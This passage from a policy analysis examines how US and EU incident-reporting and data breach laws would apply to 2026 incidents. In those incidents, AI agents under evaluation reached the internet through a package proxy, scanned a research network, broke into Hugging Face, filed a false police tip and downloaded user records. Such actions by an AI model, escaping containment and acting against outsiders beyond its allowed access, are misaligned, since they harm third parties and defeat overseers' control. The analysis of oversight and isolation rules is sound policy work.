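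Large developers must also send quarterly summaries about internal use, unless the state office agrees to another schedule. The office will be part of New York's financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that lawmakers cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

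The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to any of the 2026 incidents.

### The EU's rules for the most capable models

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must test these models, reduce their systemic risks, protect them with adequate cybersecurity, and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine companies for breaking them until 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

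Whether the duties cover an internal test is unsettled. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But it requires providers to assess risks that come from a model's development, and the Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its main training run. These can be reconciled if the duties cover the whole development of a model that the provider later sells, but not a research model that it never sells. On that reading, OpenAI's duties would extend more readily to GPT-5.6 Sol than to the research model that ran about 95% of the agents.

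The incident must also be serious enough. The Act's definition covers:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU's definition, unlike California's, sets no minimum of 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. Copying personal data might qualify as a breach of fundamental rights, since EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right.

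The details are in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can use to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Its chapter on safety and security gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. Each deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

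The Code also comes closest to an isolation rule. It lists sandboxes, such as virtual machines, among its protections against insider threats, and those threats include a model that tries to copy itself out or commit sabotage. Sandboxes would not have been enough in July, because OpenAI's agents got online through the package proxy.

### Who must notify people about stolen data

Data breach laws place the duty to notify people on the organisation that held the data, not on whoever took it. Any such duty after the attack therefore fell on Hugging Face.

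California's data breach law covers only certain kinds of personal information, such as a name together with a Social Security number, or an email address together with its password. Source code and the passwords of internal services do not count by themselves. Hugging Face would have had to notify affected Californians within 30 days only if the agents had acquired information of these kinds. If the information was in a customer's dataset, Hugging Face would have had to tell the customer, which would then notify the people affected.

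The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers any information about an identifiable person. An organisation that decides how such data is used must tell its regulator about a breach within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. An organisation that only stores data for a customer must tell the customer about the breach.

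OpenAI had no comparable duty as the source of the intrusion. It would have to give notice if someone took personal data from its own systems, possibly including data its agents had copied there.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in, so it could begin working out whom to tell. Two of the companies in Anthropic's first disclosure had noticed nothing before Anthropic contacted them. Claude Opus 4.7 had downloaded user records from a real company. A company cannot notify its users of a breach it does not know about, so in such cases users will be notified only if the tester searches its own records and tells the company, which the breach law does not require.

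### What the testers disclosed without a legal order

OpenAI and Anthropic each announced their first incidents within a week of tracing them to their own models. AISI, which no AI incident law covers, published a 35-page technical report, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

All three disclosed far more than a brief confidential report to California would have contained. Anthropic probably was not required to file even that report, because none of its incidents is known to have injured anyone and its models mostly misjudged their surroundings rather than deceiving Anthropic.

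Voluntary disclosure lets a company decide what to reveal and when. Google disclosed its model's intrusions only after a newspaper asked. According to Mission Local, Reuters in September linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, which OpenAI had not disclosed. If a developer hasn't reported any incidents, outsiders can't tell whether any occurred.

Openness can also put a company at a disadvantage. Arnold and Llerena warn that under a voluntary system, companies that share information face more scrutiny than those that don't. California's suit against OpenAI supports this warning, since much of what the state alleges matches facts OpenAI had published. A reporting duty would reduce that disadvantage by requiring the same information from OpenAI's competitors.

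### Proposals to widen the duty

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. OpenAI made its own request on 21 August, described in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It wants California's SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wants stronger protection against models that get around internal security controls.

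This would cover the attack on Hugging Face but not the false tip to the Philadelphia police, where the model only filled in a public form. It might also miss an agent that deletes an outsider's data or shuts down their server without reading anything confidential. A definition based on unauthorised actions against outsiders would cover all of these cases.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies in September to draft new AI safety rules, including a "kill switch" like the one he vetoed in 2024 (Kuang (2026), *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The resulting recommendations, released on 18 November, include independent testing throughout a model's development, wider incident reporting and verified protocols for containing risks, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

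On 7 December, many of these ideas went before the legislature in a bill called AB 1. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the bill would extend reporting to the summer's loss-of-control incidents. Developers would have 24 hours to report, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. They would also have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, and large developers would have to accept evaluators assigned by the state. The state attorney general's department is a co-sponsor (Mowshowitz, *RTFB*, 2026).

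OpenAI's 2026 timeline gives some idea of how much the definition and the deadline each matter. The table assumes that a law had covered all three events:

| What OpenAI learned | 15 days (SB 53) | 72 hours (RAISE Act) | 24 hours (AB 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents were online through the package proxy, about 26 May | 10 June | 29 May | 27 May |
| Agents were scanning its research network, 27 June | 12 July | 30 June | 28 June |
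| Its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, 20 July | 4 August | 23 July | 21 July |

Agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Even under the longest deadline, a report on the May event would have arrived a month before that, so a wider definition would have helped most. For the June warning, a tighter deadline would have mattered too, because a report after 15 days would have come a day too late. A report does not stop a test by itself, but AB 1 would also let the state issue emergency orders to contain an incident.

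Very fast reports will contain mistakes. OpenAI got the agents' main motive wrong in its first public account, according to METR's later investigation. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple initial notice when fast reporting would interfere with the response, followed by a full report once the incident is over, and the EU's Code already uses staged reporting.

### Whether to require isolation by law

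The case for a legal isolation standard is that the present rules are voluntary. Anthropic's August conditions bind evaluators who test its models with reduced safeguards, but they don't cover other developers' evaluators, and Anthropic can change the conditions. A common standard would also stop evaluators from winning work by skipping isolation checks.

A law, like a court order against OpenAI, would work better if it specified the required result. Lawmakers could require a test before each high-risk evaluation showing that no permitted service leads to the internet, with separate approval and live monitoring for any exception. A law that only required "a sandbox without direct internet access" would have allowed OpenAI's July set-up, while a ban on all outside connections would prevent evaluators from studying how agents handle live websites.

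The standard would also have to cover organisations other than developers. SB 53 applies only to developers, but Irregular built the environments in which several developers' models got online. The simplest solution is to make developers responsible for confirming that anyone who receives an unfiltered model meets the standard.

### The worry that reporting discourages testing

A developer that has to report what goes wrong in a test might run fewer tests or make them easier. Arnold and Llerena accept that this can happen when a duty to report depends on a risk assessment with no minimum requirements, because a company can avoid reporting by assessing less. They recommend setting minimum requirements, keeping reports confidential, and letting companies combine and anonymise some of them.

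Reporting rules can discourage testing, depending on what triggers a report. If a developer had to report every test in which a model showed dangerous hacking ability, the easiest way to avoid reports would be to stop testing for that ability. If it had to report only when an agent acted against an outsider, it could avoid reports by containing its tests properly, without testing any less.

A narrower trigger would also keep the state from receiving more reports than it could review. If Anthropic had reported every transcript with signs of internet access, the office would have received 9.2 million reports and probably missed the four serious break-ins among them.

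Because these deadlines start only when a company learns of an incident, a developer can also avoid the duty to report by not searching its old records. OpenAI's proposed duty to monitor would help, and so would a duty to keep transcripts. Lawmakers could also reduce penalties for companies that find and report their own failures. American aviation regulators similarly waive the penalty for many unintentional violations if the pilot reports them within ten days.

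A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). A related bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would replace the states' reporting rules with a federal duty to report within 72 hours. That duty would cover loss of control of a model even if nobody was hurt, so it would probably have applied to the attack on Hugging Face. If Congress overrode the state rules without a similar reporting duty, the public would again depend on what each company chose to disclose.
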